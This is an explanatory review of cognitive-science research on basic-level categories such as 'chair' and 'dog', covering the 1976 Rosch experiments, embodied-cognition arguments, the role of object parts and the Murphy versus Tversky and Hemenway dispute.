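# Basic-level categories and the human body as a source of conceptual agreement

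## What is a basic-level category, and why might people agree on one?

A basic-level category is a category at the middle level of a taxonomy, such as *chair* or *dog*, that people prefer when they name, recognise and learn about things. For example, the same object can be a piece of furniture, a chair and a kitchen chair, but an English speaker asked what it is will usually say "chair".

In *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, the psychologist Roger Brown (1958) asked what lies behind such choices. He started with the dime in his pocket, which was also money, a metal object, a thing, a 1952 dime, and one particular 1952 dime with its own scratches. Adults naming it for a small child say "dime" or "money" and almost never "metal object". Brown listened to many adults and found their choices so uniform that he could predict them from his own inclinations.

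Word length does not fully explain which names adults choose for children. They prefer "dog" to the longer "quadruped", but they also prefer "pineapple" to the shorter "fruit". Adults might instead choose the more common word. "Fruit" is more common than "pineapple" in print, so the count would have to include only occasions when someone names a pineapple. Nobody had such counts. Brown admitted that he had imagined both the preferences and the frequencies he used to explain them, and that even real counts would not explain why one name became more common than another.

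His own answer was that the usual name sits at the "level of usual utility". Grocery shoppers need the category *dime* because dimes are interchangeable with each other but different from nickels. They would need a name for each coin only if they were coin collectors. People also treat spoons as interchangeable with each other but different from forks, and name them accordingly. A family calls its dog Prince, while the neighbors call him "a dog". Some parents call every coin "money" at first, because all coins are alike to a toddler in that they should be kept out of the mouth. On this account, the preferred level depends on what a group of people does with a thing, and it can change when they start doing something else with it.

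### Levels, attributes and concepts

The experiments in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) gave the basic level its name and its standard tests. The paper defines a *category* as a number of objects that people consider equivalent. A *taxonomy* is a system that relates categories by class inclusion. Each category is entirely included in one larger category but does not make up all of it. For example, every kitchen chair is a chair and every chair is a piece of furniture, but not every piece of furniture is a chair. The more a category includes, the higher its level of abstraction. *Furniture* is at the superordinate level, *chair* at the basic level and *kitchen chair* at the subordinate level. An *attribute* is a property that people can ascribe to a thing, such as having legs, having a back, or being something to sit on.

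Morris and Murphy (1990), in *Converging operations on a basic level in event taxonomies*, describe the basic level, which lies in the middle of a taxonomy, as a compromise between informativeness and breadth. Knowing an informative category reveals many attributes, and having broad categories lets a person get by with few of them. If we learn that something is a table, we learn its rough shape, its function and something of its construction. Learning only that it is furniture tells us very little of that. "Coffee table" adds little to "table", and coffee tables are hard to tell from other tables. The same compromise seems to exist for activities. An acquaintance who says she plans to take a shower sounds normal, but one who says she plans to perform hygienic activities sounds evasive.

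The compromise alone does not ensure that people agree on a category. How much a category reveals depends on which attributes an observer can detect and has a use for, and observers may differ in both.

*Category* refers to the things that are grouped, and *concept* to something in the mind of the person who groups them. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts the building blocks of thoughts and say that categorising, inference, memory and learning all depend on them. On an *embodied account*, the content of concepts depends on the thinker's body. In the bluntest form of this claim, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* says under "Conceptualization" that the properties of an organism's body limit the concepts it can acquire, so organisms with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. Writers also call this family of views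 grounded, situated or 4E cognition, among other names, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Grounded Cognition* notes. The views have always had critics, some of whom grant that the body causally influences thinking but deny that it is part of the thinking.

An *affordance* is an action that an object or surface makes possible for an agent with a given body. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception. One of his examples is a seat. A person can sit on a surface that is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high, whether it is a ledge or a couch and whatever its colour. Because a child's knees are lower than an adult's, the same ledge can be a seat for one and a wall for the other. Unlike the ledge's height in centimetres, whether it offers a seat depends on the sitter as well as the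 ledge. Later researchers tested this by measuring objects in units of the observer's own body. Gibson also warned that perceiving an affordance is different from classifying an object, since a person can see what a thing is good for whatever name they give it, or without naming it at all.

### Features that cluster in the world

Tversky and Hemenway recall in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* that scholars once widely saw categories as conventions that differ from culture to culture. Rosch and colleagues quote one proponent, the anthropologist Edmund Leach, who held that a young child perceives the world as a continuum, with no separate things in it, and learns from adults to lay a grid of names over it.

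They reply that this would be reasonable only in an unstructured world, where every attribute occurred equally often with every other. In the actual world, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, and objects that look like chairs are more likely to support a sitting person than objects that look like cats. Attributes come in clusters, and the hypothesis is that the basic level is where category boundaries best match the gaps between clusters. On this *world-structure explanation*, people agree because attributes cluster in the world, whoever observes it.

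If this explanation is right, a mind with a different body should settle on the same level as people do, as long as its senses register roughly the same attributes and it has some reason to keep the number of categories small. Even a creature that had no legs and never sat down could notice that seats, backs and chair legs occur together.

Eleanor Rosch soon qualified this in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), where she wrote that the structure belongs to the perceived world and not to "a metaphysical world without a knower". A dog's perceived world must include smells that humans cannot detect, and its body makes it interact with objects differently. The perceived world of a bat, a frog or a bee must differ from ours even more. On this version, agreement should gradually decrease as senses and ways of acting diverge.

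Rosch also came to doubt a more fundamental assumption, that attributes exist in the real world for any organism able to perceive them. Some of the attributes people had listed seemed to depend on prior knowledge. "Seat", as an attribute of a chair, seemed to mean nothing until one knew that the object was a chair. A piano is "large" for a piece of furniture but not for a building. "You eat on it", said of a table, presupposes a good deal of knowledge about human beings. If people arrive at some attributes only after they have the categories, clusters of those attributes cannot fully explain the categories. Rosch thought that real-world constraints and the human reworking of attributes were probably both at work all the time, which she conceded left the scientist with "no clear place" to begin the analysis.

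### Bodies that are alike

In *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson explain the basic level mainly in terms of the body. They characterise it by four conditions. It is the highest level at which one mental image can stand for the whole category, members have similar overall shapes, and a person uses similar movements to deal with them. It is also the level at which people organise most of their knowledge. For example, a person can picture a chair and knows how to sit on one, but nobody can picture a piece of furniture that is no particular kind of furniture, and no movement suits furniture in general.

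Forming images, perceiving shapes and moving all depend on the body and brain, so Lakoff and Johnson conclude that the line between the basic level and the others cannot come from a mind-independent reality alone. The *shared-body explanation* is that people agree on basic-level categories because their bodies, senses and ways of acting are alike.

Lakoff and Johnson argue that the concepts *front* and *back* make sense only for beings that have fronts and backs. People see from the front, walk towards the front and handle things at the front, and they project fronts onto televisions and cars. For contrast, Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a planet of uniform stationary spheres that perceive equally in all directions. By the same reasoning, a mind with a different body might prefer another level of category, or form groups that cut across the human ones. A wheeled machine that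 cannot sit and only ever steers round furniture would have little reason to distinguish a chair from a table, and a mouse could use the underside of either as cover.

The strong reading of this prediction is that a mind with a different body could not acquire the concept *chair* at all. The weak reading is that it could acquire the concept but would seldom use it, much as English speakers have the concept *furniture* but usually say "chair". Agreeing on the basic level means preferring the same concepts, so such a mind would not share our basic level even if only the weak reading is true.

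Lakoff and Johnson also concede that, for physical objects at the basic level, the link between human categories and divisions of things in the world is "quite accurate". They give an evolutionary reason: kinds of animals have evolved distinct shapes to suit their environments, and human eyes and limbs have evolved to deal with such shapes. Their view is therefore closer to Rosch's 1978 view than their attack on "metaphysical realism" suggests, since both hold that the world has divisions and that the perceiver matters. The two views would differ about a creature with good eyes but no human limbs. If the structure of the world explains basic-level categories, we would still expect that creature to have the category *chair*.

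### Language and artefacts that people share

Parents name things as their neighbours do, and in Brown's account they "unwittingly transmit their own cognitive structures" to their children when they do it. A child who calls every four-legged animal "dog" may have formed a perfectly good category, but adults don't supply the word "quadruped". They make the child narrow "dog" to its normal range, and the child meets the wider category again years later at school. Some of the categories parents pass on have little to do with either bodies or clusters of features. Brown's most serious example is race. In a caste division, people treat a whole group as equivalent and then give it a generic name, and the child learns both the division and the name.

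If this is the source of agreement, a mind's upbringing matters a great deal and its body hardly matters. Any mind that learned its words from people, among the things people make, should prefer the human level whatever its body, while a mind with a human body that grew up among other practices might not. An AI system could similarly agree with people because it learned from human labels, text or photographs, which this report calls *inheritance from human data*.

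In a footnote, Brown distinguished manufactured things from natural ones. Coins differ in size, weight and hue far more between denominations than within one, because mints make them to fit the same categories that the names express. A child might therefore sort coins correctly without hearing their names, though Brown allowed that the child might instead separate the shiny ones from the dingy ones. He thought perception forces no single way of sorting dogs, people, flowers and insects, so names must be the child's main clue. Lakoff and Johnson hold nearly the opposite view, that human categories fit nature best for living kinds.

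Manufacture also makes the other two explanations harder to separate. Gibson observed that people have changed the shapes and substances of their surroundings to change what those surroundings let them do. Chairs, for example, have seats at knee height because people built them to fit human bodies. An observer without a body could still find the cluster of features that chairs share, but the cluster exists because of human bodies. For chairs, then, both explanations can be true: world structure explains how an observer finds the category today, and shared bodies explain how the category came to exist. Oaks and trout are a cleaner test because they did not get their features in this way.

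### What human agreement can show about other minds

People everywhere settle on categories such as *chair* and *dog*. If they do so because these groups stand out in the world, then any capable observer of the same world would settle on them too. But the fact that people agree does little to support that explanation.

The reason is a matter of probability. Evidence favours one explanation over another only as far as the first made it more likely:

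P(world | agreement) / P(body | agreement) = [P(agreement | world) / P(agreement | body)] × [P(world) / P(body)]

Suppose, for simplicity, that either the structure of the world or our shared kind of body explains why people agree on basic-level categories, but not both. Someone starts with even odds between the two explanations and would expect wide agreement under either, with illustrative probabilities of 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second. Observing the agreement shifts the odds only to about 1.06 to 1 in favor of the first. Observing more people barely helps, because they all have the same kind of body. Similarly, a thousand readings from one thermometer can show that it is consistent, but not whether another make of thermometer would give the same reading.

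If people agree because they share a body, their agreement is only weak evidence that differently built minds would agree too. Such a mind might still arrive at *chair*, through statistical patterns it finds itself or through human teachers. To separate the explanations, researchers need cases in which the objects stay the same but the body, senses or upbringing changes, such as people born blind or without hands, pigeons, and robots with grippers. An AI system trained only on photographs that people took and labelled is a poor test case, because we would expect it to answer "chair" under any of the three explanations.

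## What did the 1976 experiments find at the middle level?

Rosch and colleagues ran twelve experiments to find out whether one level of a taxonomy stands out from the others. In the first four, they looked at what members of a category share in the attributes people list for them, the movements people make with them, and their outlines. In the other eight, they tested whether people recognise, name and learn some categories more easily than others. Nearly all the adults were psychology students. Their agreement alone is not enough to decide between the world-structure and shared-body explanations, but some of the experiments depend more on the body than others. For example, the movements people make to sit down depend on having knees, whereas a computer can compare outlines.

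### Attributes

For the first experiment, Rosch and colleagues needed taxonomies that ordinary English speakers agree about. They started from common concrete nouns and kept an object only if five judges all gave it the same superordinate and at least two of the same subordinates. This left nine taxonomies with 90 names. Under *furniture*, for example, came *table*, *lamp* and *chair*, and under *chair* came *kitchen chair* and *living room chair*. They divided the names into ten sets and gave each set to 20 students, who listed every attribute they could think of. All the names in a set were at the same level, so nobody saw both "furniture" and "chair".

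An attribute counted as shared if at least six of the 20 students wrote it down. Seven other people then checked the lists, and the experimenters changed an entry only when all seven agreed. After these corrections, furniture had no shared attributes, while tables, lamps and chairs averaged 7.0 and their subordinates 7.8. Vehicles had 1 at the superordinate level, 11.7 at the basic level and 16.8 at the subordinate level. In six of the nine taxonomies, including these two, the number rose more from superordinate to basic than from basic to subordinate. The other three, *tree*, *fish* and *bird*, showed a different pattern.

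The attributes also differed in kind. Seven out of ten at the superordinate level were very general functions, such as that tools "make things" and "fix things". *Saw* added a handle, teeth, a blade and a sharp edge, while *hack hand saw* added nothing. Many of the attributes added at the basic level are parts, a fact that Tversky and Hemenway later made central to their own account.

Part of this pattern was inevitable because Rosch and colleagues assumed in their scoring that whatever is true of chairs is true of kitchen chairs, so the attribute count could never fall as categories became narrower. The evidence for a basic level is therefore how much the count rose from one level to the next. Morris and Murphy found that people do not consistently reason the way the scoring rule assumes. Their participants agreed that washing one's hands normally involves soap, but not that washing one's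 hands quickly does.

Two paid participants repeated the task with real objects. Each found 20 examples of each of nine kinds of thing, looking at home, in shops, on the street and in books. Both listed every attribute on the corrected lists and added only about one more per kind. This makes it unlikely that the lists merely reflect how memory stores the names of things. Rosch's later doubt about attributes such as "seat" remains, because both participants already knew what a chair was before they began.

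### Movements

A *motor programme* is the ordered sequence of body movements that a person makes when using an object. To sit on a chair, for example, people turn their body, position their feet, bend their knees and waist, touch the seat, release their weight and lean back. Rosch and colleagues predicted that the basic level would be the highest level at which people use much the same motor programme for every member of a category.

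The researchers collected 200 written descriptions from students who were native English speakers, using the same ten sets of names with 20 students per set. An experimenter first mimed riding a bicycle and had everyone practise naming the movements of different body parts. The students then had three minutes per object to write down, in as much detail as they could, the muscle movements they make when they use it.

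Coders first divided each description into activities, because some students wrote about sitting on a chair and others about carrying one. Within each activity they recorded the body part, what it did and when in the sequence this happened. They treated two movements as the same only if all three matched. For example, bending the knees after turning one's back to the chair and before touching it is a different movement from bending them, once seated, to put one's feet up on a desk. The coders relaxed the rule about order for movements that happen at the same time, such as steering and pressing a pedal. A movement counted as shared if at least four of the 20 students described it. Three coders working independently agreed at least 88% of the time on a sample of nine descriptions.

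The table shows these counts beside the corrected attribute counts. Each cell gives the superordinate, basic and subordinate figures in that order.

| Taxonomy | Shared attributes | Shared movements |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 / 8.3 / 8.7 | 0 / 16.7 / 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 / 8.3 / 9.5 | 4 / 21.3 / 20.5 |
| Tool | 3 / 8.7 / 9.2 | 2 / 19.2 / 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 / 8.3 / 9.7 | 2 / 19.0 / 19.2 |
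| Furniture | 0 / 7.0 / 7.8 | 1 / 11.7 / 12.3 |
| Vehicle | 1 / 11.7 / 16.8 | 1 / 18.0 / 18.2 |

For furniture, the only movement students shared was scanning it with their eyes. For tools they shared two, grasping with the hand and grasping with the fingers. Below the basic level almost nothing changed. Living room chairs gained a sinking of the body, kitchen chairs lost a turn of the head, and Levis gained an extension of the toes. Rosch and colleagues thought most such differences were random, because a movement could fall just above or below the cut-off of four students by chance. The scoring rule did not force this result, as it partly did for attributes, because they counted lost movements as well as gained ones. However, if people use a kitchen chair exactly as they use any other chair, their movements explain only why they say "chair" and not "furniture", not why they say "chair"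 and not "kitchen chair".

Most of these data are descriptions of movements that people imagined. As a check, four students who did not know the purpose of the experiment sat down on a chair, ate a small bunch of grapes, put on a sock and hammered a nail while their classmates wrote down what they saw. In three of the four cases the observers reported every movement that the earlier students had imagined. They also added an average of 2.7 movements to lists that averaged 19. So the imagined descriptions were fairly accurate, at least for these objects. But chairs, grapes, socks and hammers are all at the basic level, so this check did not test the difference between levels.

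Superordinates may have low counts partly because people imagine different members of the category. Asked about "fruit", one student might imagine peeling an orange and another eating grapes, so few of their movements would match. Yet a person could eat an apple and a peach in nearly the same way. Rosch and colleagues mention that sitting on a chair and sitting down in a car produced quite different lists, but they did not systematically compare the movements for neighbouring categories. They therefore showed that people's movements agree within basic-level categories, but not that movements change at the boundary between *apple* and *peach*.

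They also declined to say whether attributes or actions come first, a question they considered unimportant for their purposes. They noted that the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget had argued that action is important in how children form concepts. Both explanations of agreement fit the result. On the shared-body explanation, people group chairs together because they sit on them in the same way. On the world-structure explanation, chairs are similar to begin with, and similar objects lead any one kind of body to move in similar ways.

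### Outlines

For a measure that did not depend on anyone's descriptions, Rosch and colleagues turned to shape. They collected at least 100 pictures for each of 16 kinds of object: four kinds each of clothing, vehicles, animals and furniture. After discarding pictures with an unusual view or something in the way, they chose four of each kind at random. The outline of an object depends on the viewpoint, so they asked 61 students how they imagined each one. Nearly all imagined furniture from the front and vehicles from the side, and the experimenters used those views. They then traced the outlines, scaled them to equal area, laid one over another and calculated

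overlap = area inside both outlines / (area inside only the first + area inside only the second)

For example, two outlines that each have an area of 100 and share 80 of it score 80 / (20 + 20) = 2. If they share only 50, they score 50 / (50 + 50) = 0.5.

For 15 of the 16 kinds, an outline overlapped more with others of its own kind than with other members of the same superordinate. A shirt, for instance, matched other shirts better than it matched a shoe, a sock or a pair of trousers. The one exception had the smallest difference. Six kinds happened to contain two subordinates, such as sports cars and sedans. In five of them, outlines overlapped more within a subordinate than across the two. But in all six, the gain in overlap from the basic to the subordinate level was smaller than the gain from the superordinate to the basic level.

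This experiment gives the world-structure explanation its best support of the twelve, because a computer calculated the overlap. People still influenced the result, since they had sorted the pictures into shirts and shoes beforehand and students' imaginations determined the viewpoint. The experiment therefore shows that human categories contain objects with similar outlines, but not that a program given unlabelled outlines would sort them into the same categories.

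In the fourth experiment, the researchers averaged pairs of outlines by drawing a line midway between them. One group of 20 students saw 32 averages of two objects from the same basic-level category, such as two chairs. Another group of 20 saw 32 averages of objects from different basic-level categories, such as a chair and a bed. Everyone chose from eight superordinate names, so guessing would give about four correct answers. The first group chose the right superordinate for 27 drawings on average and named the object itself for 25. The second group chose correctly for 11, but did no better than chance when neither of the two objects remained recognisable. Averages of two objects from the same subordinate category were no easier to name than averages of objects from two subordinates of the same basic-level category. People could therefore recognise the average shape of a basic-level category,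 such as chair, but not of a superordinate, such as furniture.

### Recognising and naming

If hearing a name brings an object's shape to mind, it should also make the object easier to see. Rosch and colleagues showed 80 students a picture for a fifth of a second behind a mask of coloured shapes and asked which side of the card it was on. Students who heard no name were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had just heard the basic-level name and 88% for those who had heard the subordinate name. The superordinate name did not help. Students who heard it were right 69% of the time, which was not significantly worse than hearing no name.

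Another experiment measured how quickly students could say that two photographs were identical. Hearing the basic-level name first reduced the average time from 601 to 554 milliseconds, and the subordinate name had a similar effect. The superordinate name again had no significant effect.

In the seventh experiment, basic-level names did better than subordinate ones for the first time. Forty-five students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Each student heard names at only one level. Students took 535 milliseconds to confirm a correct basic-level name, 591 for a superordinate and 659 for a subordinate. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise an object at the basic level, for example as a chair. They speculated that people then infer that it is furniture, and have to look for further details to see that it is a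 kitchen chair.

People also preferred basic-level names when they could choose freely. Ninety students wrote names under pictures of the 54 subordinate objects, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names were at the basic level. Forty other students, tested on the superordinate and subordinate names, knew nearly all of them except those for some trees and fish. People were not simply choosing the more common word, since the superordinate was more common in print than the basic-level name in nine of 15 comparisons, yet almost nobody used it. This does not fully answer Brown's question about frequency, because the counts covered only words in print.

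Some students saw both kitchen chairs and living room chairs in the same packet and still wrote "chair" for each, but nobody had asked them to help a listener tell the chairs apart. Rosch later wrote that a man choosing among chairs in a furniture shop would obviously think and speak at another level.

### Children and signers

Young children could group pictures at the basic level before they could at the superordinate level. Rosch and colleagues showed children three pictures and asked for the two that were the same kind of thing. When two belonged to the same basic-level category, as with two cats and a car, three-year-olds chose correctly 99% of the time. When the two shared only a superordinate category, they were correct 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Four-year-olds scored 100% at the basic level and 96% at the superordinate level. The three-year-olds could name only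 65% of the basic-level pairs, so they were not simply matching names.

But a child could have matched the two cats because both were animals or because they looked alike. The easier test didn't require distinguishing cats from dogs, because the odd one out was never a dog.

In a harder test, children had to sort 16 pictures into four groups. Among kindergarteners and first-graders, 14 of 16 succeeded with basic-level groups and 8 of 16 with superordinate groups. Rosch and colleagues reported the difference as significant, with a chi-squared of 3.64. The usual cut-off is 3.84, so the difference is significant only in a one-sided test. All the older children and adults succeeded with both kinds of group.

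Children's early names for objects are also mostly at this level. In weekly two-hour recordings of a girl whom Brown called Sarah, nearly all her early names for objects in the nine taxonomies were basic-level. Thirty three-year-olds gave 270 names for pictures, all but one at the basic level. They often called grapes "blueberries", which is wrong but still basic-level. These results could equally come from the words children hear. The experimenters acknowledged that adults may use mostly basic-level words with children, and counted this in favour of their theory, but it would also fit Brown's view that parents pass on their own categories.

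Penny Boyes-Braem, one of the experimenters and a fluent signer, interviewed three deaf native signers and a hearing linguist about American Sign Language. Among categories of nonliving things, they knew established signs for 90% of the basic-level categories, 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates. So the preference for the basic level is not limited to English words, although signers and English speakers live among the same objects and have similar bodies.

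### Trees, fish and birds

For living things, Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level to consist of categories such as *oak*, *trout* and *sparrow*. The anthropologist Brent Berlin had collected evidence that the first plant names to develop in a language are usually genus names, such as *oak* or *maple*. But the students treated *tree*, *fish* and *bird* as basic, one level higher.

*Tree* had 10 shared attributes, and *maple*, *birch* and *oak* averaged only 11.0. *Bird* had 14, and the kinds of bird averaged 16.0. The number of movements students shared did not jump at the expected level either, falling from eight for *tree* to an average of 6.0 for the three kinds of tree. The signers had signs for *tree*, *fish* and *bird*, but for only 22% of the categories one level below. Since nobody had listed attributes for *plant* or *animal*, the experimenters could not test whether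 *tree* and *bird* had many more shared attributes than those broader categories. They inferred that *tree* was basic from the small gain below it.

They thought the most likely reason was that students from the city knew little about kinds of trees and fish. The movement lists also suggest that the students did little with these plants and animals. With birds they mainly looked, scanning, following the bird with their eyes and tilting their heads back. People who only look at birds will treat a sparrow much as they treat an eagle. This fits Brown's idea that the preferred level depends on use.

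### Actions at three levels

Later researchers asked whether actions also have a basic level. Morris and Murphy modelled an experiment on the motor study, but asked students to list the actions that make up an event, such as a meal, breakfast or a quick breakfast. After judges corrected the lists, they averaged 4.6 actions for superordinate events, 11.9 for basic-level ones and 12.3 for subordinate ones, the same pattern as for objects. But when other students rated how similar short stories about the events were, the superordinate categories were the most distinct from each other, which is not true of objects.

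In *The characterization of actions at the superordinate, basic and subordinate level* (2021), Zhuang and Lingnau studied single actions. Three groups of 20 German speakers listed features of three superordinate actions (locomotion, ingestion and cleaning), six basic ones such as *to drink*, or twelve subordinate ones such as *to drink water*. A feature counted if at least six of the 20 gave it. People shared more features for basic actions than for superordinate or subordinate ones.

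Movement features accounted for part of this. Zhuang and Lingnau ranked all 21 actions by their number of movement features, giving higher ranks to actions with more features. The average rank was 16.2 for basic-level actions, 9.9 for subordinate ones and 5.0 for superordinate ones. Only the difference between basic and superordinate actions was significant. They found no significant difference between levels in how many body parts or objects people listed, but with only three superordinate actions, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

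These results match the motor experiment's finding that people share few movements above the basic level. They differ from the attribute experiment's results below that level, because subordinate actions had fewer shared features than basic ones. Zhuang and Lingnau were unsure why. One likely reason is that the 1976 scoring rule counted every basic-level attribute as an attribute of the subordinates too.

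Zhuang and Lingnau also tested how quickly people could match a name to a photograph of an action. Participants matched basic-level names faster than superordinate ones but no faster than subordinate ones, whereas for objects the basic level had been fastest. Zhuang and Lingnau suggest this may be because German names for subordinate actions contain the basic name. For example, *Brustschwimmen* (breaststroke) contains *schwimmen* (to swim), so someone who hears the longer word also hears the shorter one.

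## Why do parts cluster at the middle level?

When Rosch and colleagues counted the attributes that people list for objects, the total rose sharply at the basic level, and many of the new attributes were parts. In 1984, Tversky and Hemenway built on this finding to explain why such different measures, including how fast people recognise a thing, how they move when using it and what they call it, all pick out the same level. They argued that all of these depend on an object's *part structure*, meaning its parts and how they are arranged.

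### From appearance to use

The argument starts from the claim that an object's parts and their arrangement largely determine its shape. Two chairs look alike because each has a seat on legs with a back behind it. This would explain why people can recognise the average shape of two chairs but not that of a chair and a bed.

People direct most of their movements at the parts of objects. They sit on the seat of a chair and lean against its back, and they remove the peel of a banana and eat the pulp. They therefore handle objects with the same parts in much the same way. People mostly need separate words for things that look different and that they use differently, so names come last in the argument.

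The names of parts connect these steps because they refer to both appearance and function. "Handle" refers to something long, thin and sized to fit a hand, and also to something for grasping. "Seat" refers to both a squarish horizontal surface and a place to sit. Other attributes usually cover only one of the two: "red" describes an appearance and "used for fixing" describes a use. Someone who sees a handle can infer what to do with the object before anyone explains it. Tversky and Hemenway thought this inference from structure to function made the basic level so informative.

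They considered whether shape could replace parts in the explanation and decided that it could not. An object's outline changes when the object or the viewer moves, while its parts stay the same. A television's screen and a bureau's drawers hardly affect the outline, but people would struggle to identify either object without them. Events also have a basic level, and a restaurant meal has parts, such as ordering and paying, but no shape.

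### Counting the parts

To test the idea, Tversky and Hemenway used the 1976 attribute lists for six taxonomies, including furniture, tools and fruit. They counted an attribute as a part if it fitted into a sentence such as "a saw has a handle" and most untrained judges agreed. For example, they counted a saw's blade and teeth as parts, but not "sharp" or "cuts". They also collected new lists for *plant*, *animal*, *tree*, *flower*, *bird* and *fish*, and took lists for narrower categories such as *robin* from other researchers. The table gives the percentage of attributes that were parts, before and after judges corrected the lists.

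| Lists | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, corrected | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Objects, uncorrected | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Living things, corrected | 40% | 52% | 38% |
| Living things, uncorrected | 25% | 70% | 46% |

The six object superordinates had only ten corrected attributes between them, so the 20% that were parts amounts to two, one of which was the seeds of fruit. The contrast with the basic level is still large, since basic-level categories such as *chair* had between five and six parts on average.

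In the uncorrected lists, but not the corrected ones, people listed fewer parts for a desk lamp than for a lamp, although every part of a lamp is also a part of a desk lamp. Tversky and Hemenway explained this by supposing that people try to be informative and silently compare a thing with others at the same level. People mention a trunk for *tree* because it distinguishes a tree from a bush, but for *pine* they mention needles, because an oak has a trunk too. If this is right, the lists depend both on what things are like and on which alternatives people have in mind, and those alternatives come from categories that people already have.

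The lists for living things included attributes for *plant* and *animal*, which nobody had listed in 1976. American students listed far more parts for *bird* than for *animal*, which confirmed that *bird* and *tree* were basic for them. Other attributes showed no such increase. Students also thought of parts sooner at this level. For basic-level categories, 71% of the parts they listed came in the first half of their lists, compared with about half at the other levels.

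The pattern was less sharp than for objects, because judges agreed that all plants have stems and roots and all animals have tails and eyes. Part structure can therefore also be useful above the basic level. According to *Superordinate Categorization Based on the Perceptual Organization of Parts*, people use it to distinguish broad classes of living things that grow in different ways.

Tversky and Hemenway then compared categories at the same level. If parts mark the boundaries between basic-level categories, few of those categories should share any given part. They counted how many of 20 kinds of vehicle had each attribute. The median part belonged to three kinds and the median non-part attribute to six. The difference went in the same direction for clothing, furniture, weapons, animals and plants. Below the basic level, the difference was reversed. Among ten kinds of table, the median part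 belonged to nine and the median non-part attribute to two. Kinds of bird, fish and flower gave similar results, though kinds of tree did not. At the basic level, therefore, parts are both what chairs have in common and what distinguishes them from lamps.

Some parts of an object matter more to people than others. In a final study, 15 students rated how good each part of an object was, from 1 for a very good part to 7 for a bad one. The seat of a chair scored 1.6, its back 2.2, its legs 3.3 and its buttons 5.9. The blade of a saw scored 1.1 and rust scored 6.2. Students agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.66 depending on the object. The best parts tended to be both easy to see and important for using the object. Tversky and Hemenway doubted that separate ratings could distinguish these two qualities, partly because a word like "seat" refers to both.

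### Categories without parts

These findings fit two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that objects in the world fall into clusters that have different parts. The second is that people preferentially attend to parts and build their concepts around them. The first could be true without the second. If chairs and lamps differ in their parts, people with no special interest in parts could still tell them apart by noticing whatever differences there were.

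Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, tested the claim about the mind by inventing categories in which parts did not cluster at any level. He made 16 rectangular patterns from coloured paper, varying their colour, size, edge and the small squares, lines or circles inside them. The categories formed a hierarchy. At the top, for instance, a "NOP" was any blue or yellow pattern. Some NOPs were "LARs", which had wavy edges and solid squares inside, and LARs could be large ("PIMs") or small ("HOBs"). Murphy scattered the squares differently in each pattern so that none could serve as a fixed part.

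In the first experiment he checked that the design had worked. Students listed an average of 1.0 attributes for the top categories, 6.75 for the middle ones and 7.62 for the lowest, much like the 1976 pattern for real objects. Four judges found an average of only 0.5, 1.25 and 1.875 parts at the same three levels, so parts did not cluster at the middle level.

In the second experiment, 11 students rated how similar pairs of patterns were on a scale from 1 to 9. Two patterns from the same lowest category scored 7.9, two that shared only a middle category scored 6.5, two that shared only a top category scored 2.2, and unrelated patterns scored 1.7. To measure how well a level separates things, Murphy subtracted the similarity between its categories from the similarity within them:

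middle level: 6.5 − 2.2 = 4.3

lowest level: 7.9 − 6.5 = 1.4

top level: 2.2 − 1.7 = 0.5

The middle level was clearly the best separated. In the third experiment, 18 other students learned all the names and then took a timed name-matching test like the one from 1976. They confirmed middle-level names in 688 milliseconds, lowest-level names in 776 and top-level names in 779. So the middle level had its usual advantage even though its categories had almost no parts.

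People might still rely only on parts when parts are available, so Murphy used drawings of invented tools whose shapes differed at the middle level for the last two experiments. Some were for pounding and resembled a hammer or a brick, and others resembled a knife or a pizza cutter. One group saw plain black-and-white drawings, and another saw the same drawings with a colour and texture added to each middle-level category, so that all the "hammers", for example, were red with dots. The table shows the average time, in milliseconds, to confirm a correct name.

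| Drawings | Lowest level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 862 | 811 | 980 |
| Colour and texture added at the middle level | 1,132 | 854 | 955 |
| Colour, size and texture added at the top level | 1,072 | 881 | 854 |

Adding colour and texture at the middle level widened its lead over the lowest level from 51 to 278 milliseconds. In the fifth experiment (last row), Murphy added the features at the top level instead, making all the pounding tools large, red and dotted and the cutting tools small, green and striped. The middle level then lost its advantage over the top one. Students were still fastest at the middle level when they had to reject a wrong name, but the differences were no longer statistically reliable.

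Murphy concluded that distinctive parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a level to be basic. In his view, a level is basic when its categories are both informative and distinctive, whatever kind of attribute makes them so. Parts usually make categories of real objects informative and distinctive because of how the world happens to be.

### The dispute over the paper patterns

Tversky and Hemenway (1991) replied in *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli* that the patterns looked like postage stamps. The patterns had no function and all had the same overall shape, whereas real basic-level categories differ in shape. If the patterns resembled any natural categories, even the broadest groups of them resembled subordinate categories, which makes them a poor guide to the basic level.

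Tversky and Hemenway accepted the tool drawings as more natural but interpreted the results differently. In their view, colour and texture had made the lowest-level names slower to confirm, not the middle-level names faster, just as painting every kind of chair green with red stripes would make it harder to tell an armchair from a kitchen chair. The top and middle levels came out equal in the fifth experiment, which does not prove that the basic level had disappeared. Tversky and Hemenway also thought it pointless to ask whether parts were necessary or sufficient, since decades of research had failed to find necessary and sufficient features for ordinary categories.

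In *More on parts in object concepts*, Murphy (1991) conceded that the patterns were unnatural and that someone should repeat the work with more realistic objects. But he said they had still produced the usual basic-level results on three measures. He argued that insisting that experimental categories have distinctive shapes and functions assumed the answer to the question he was testing. He agreed that the colours had worked by making some categories easier or harder to tell apart, because that was his own explanation of the basic level. He also noted that the 1984 evidence was a correlation, and that testing whether parts cause the advantage requires changing the parts.

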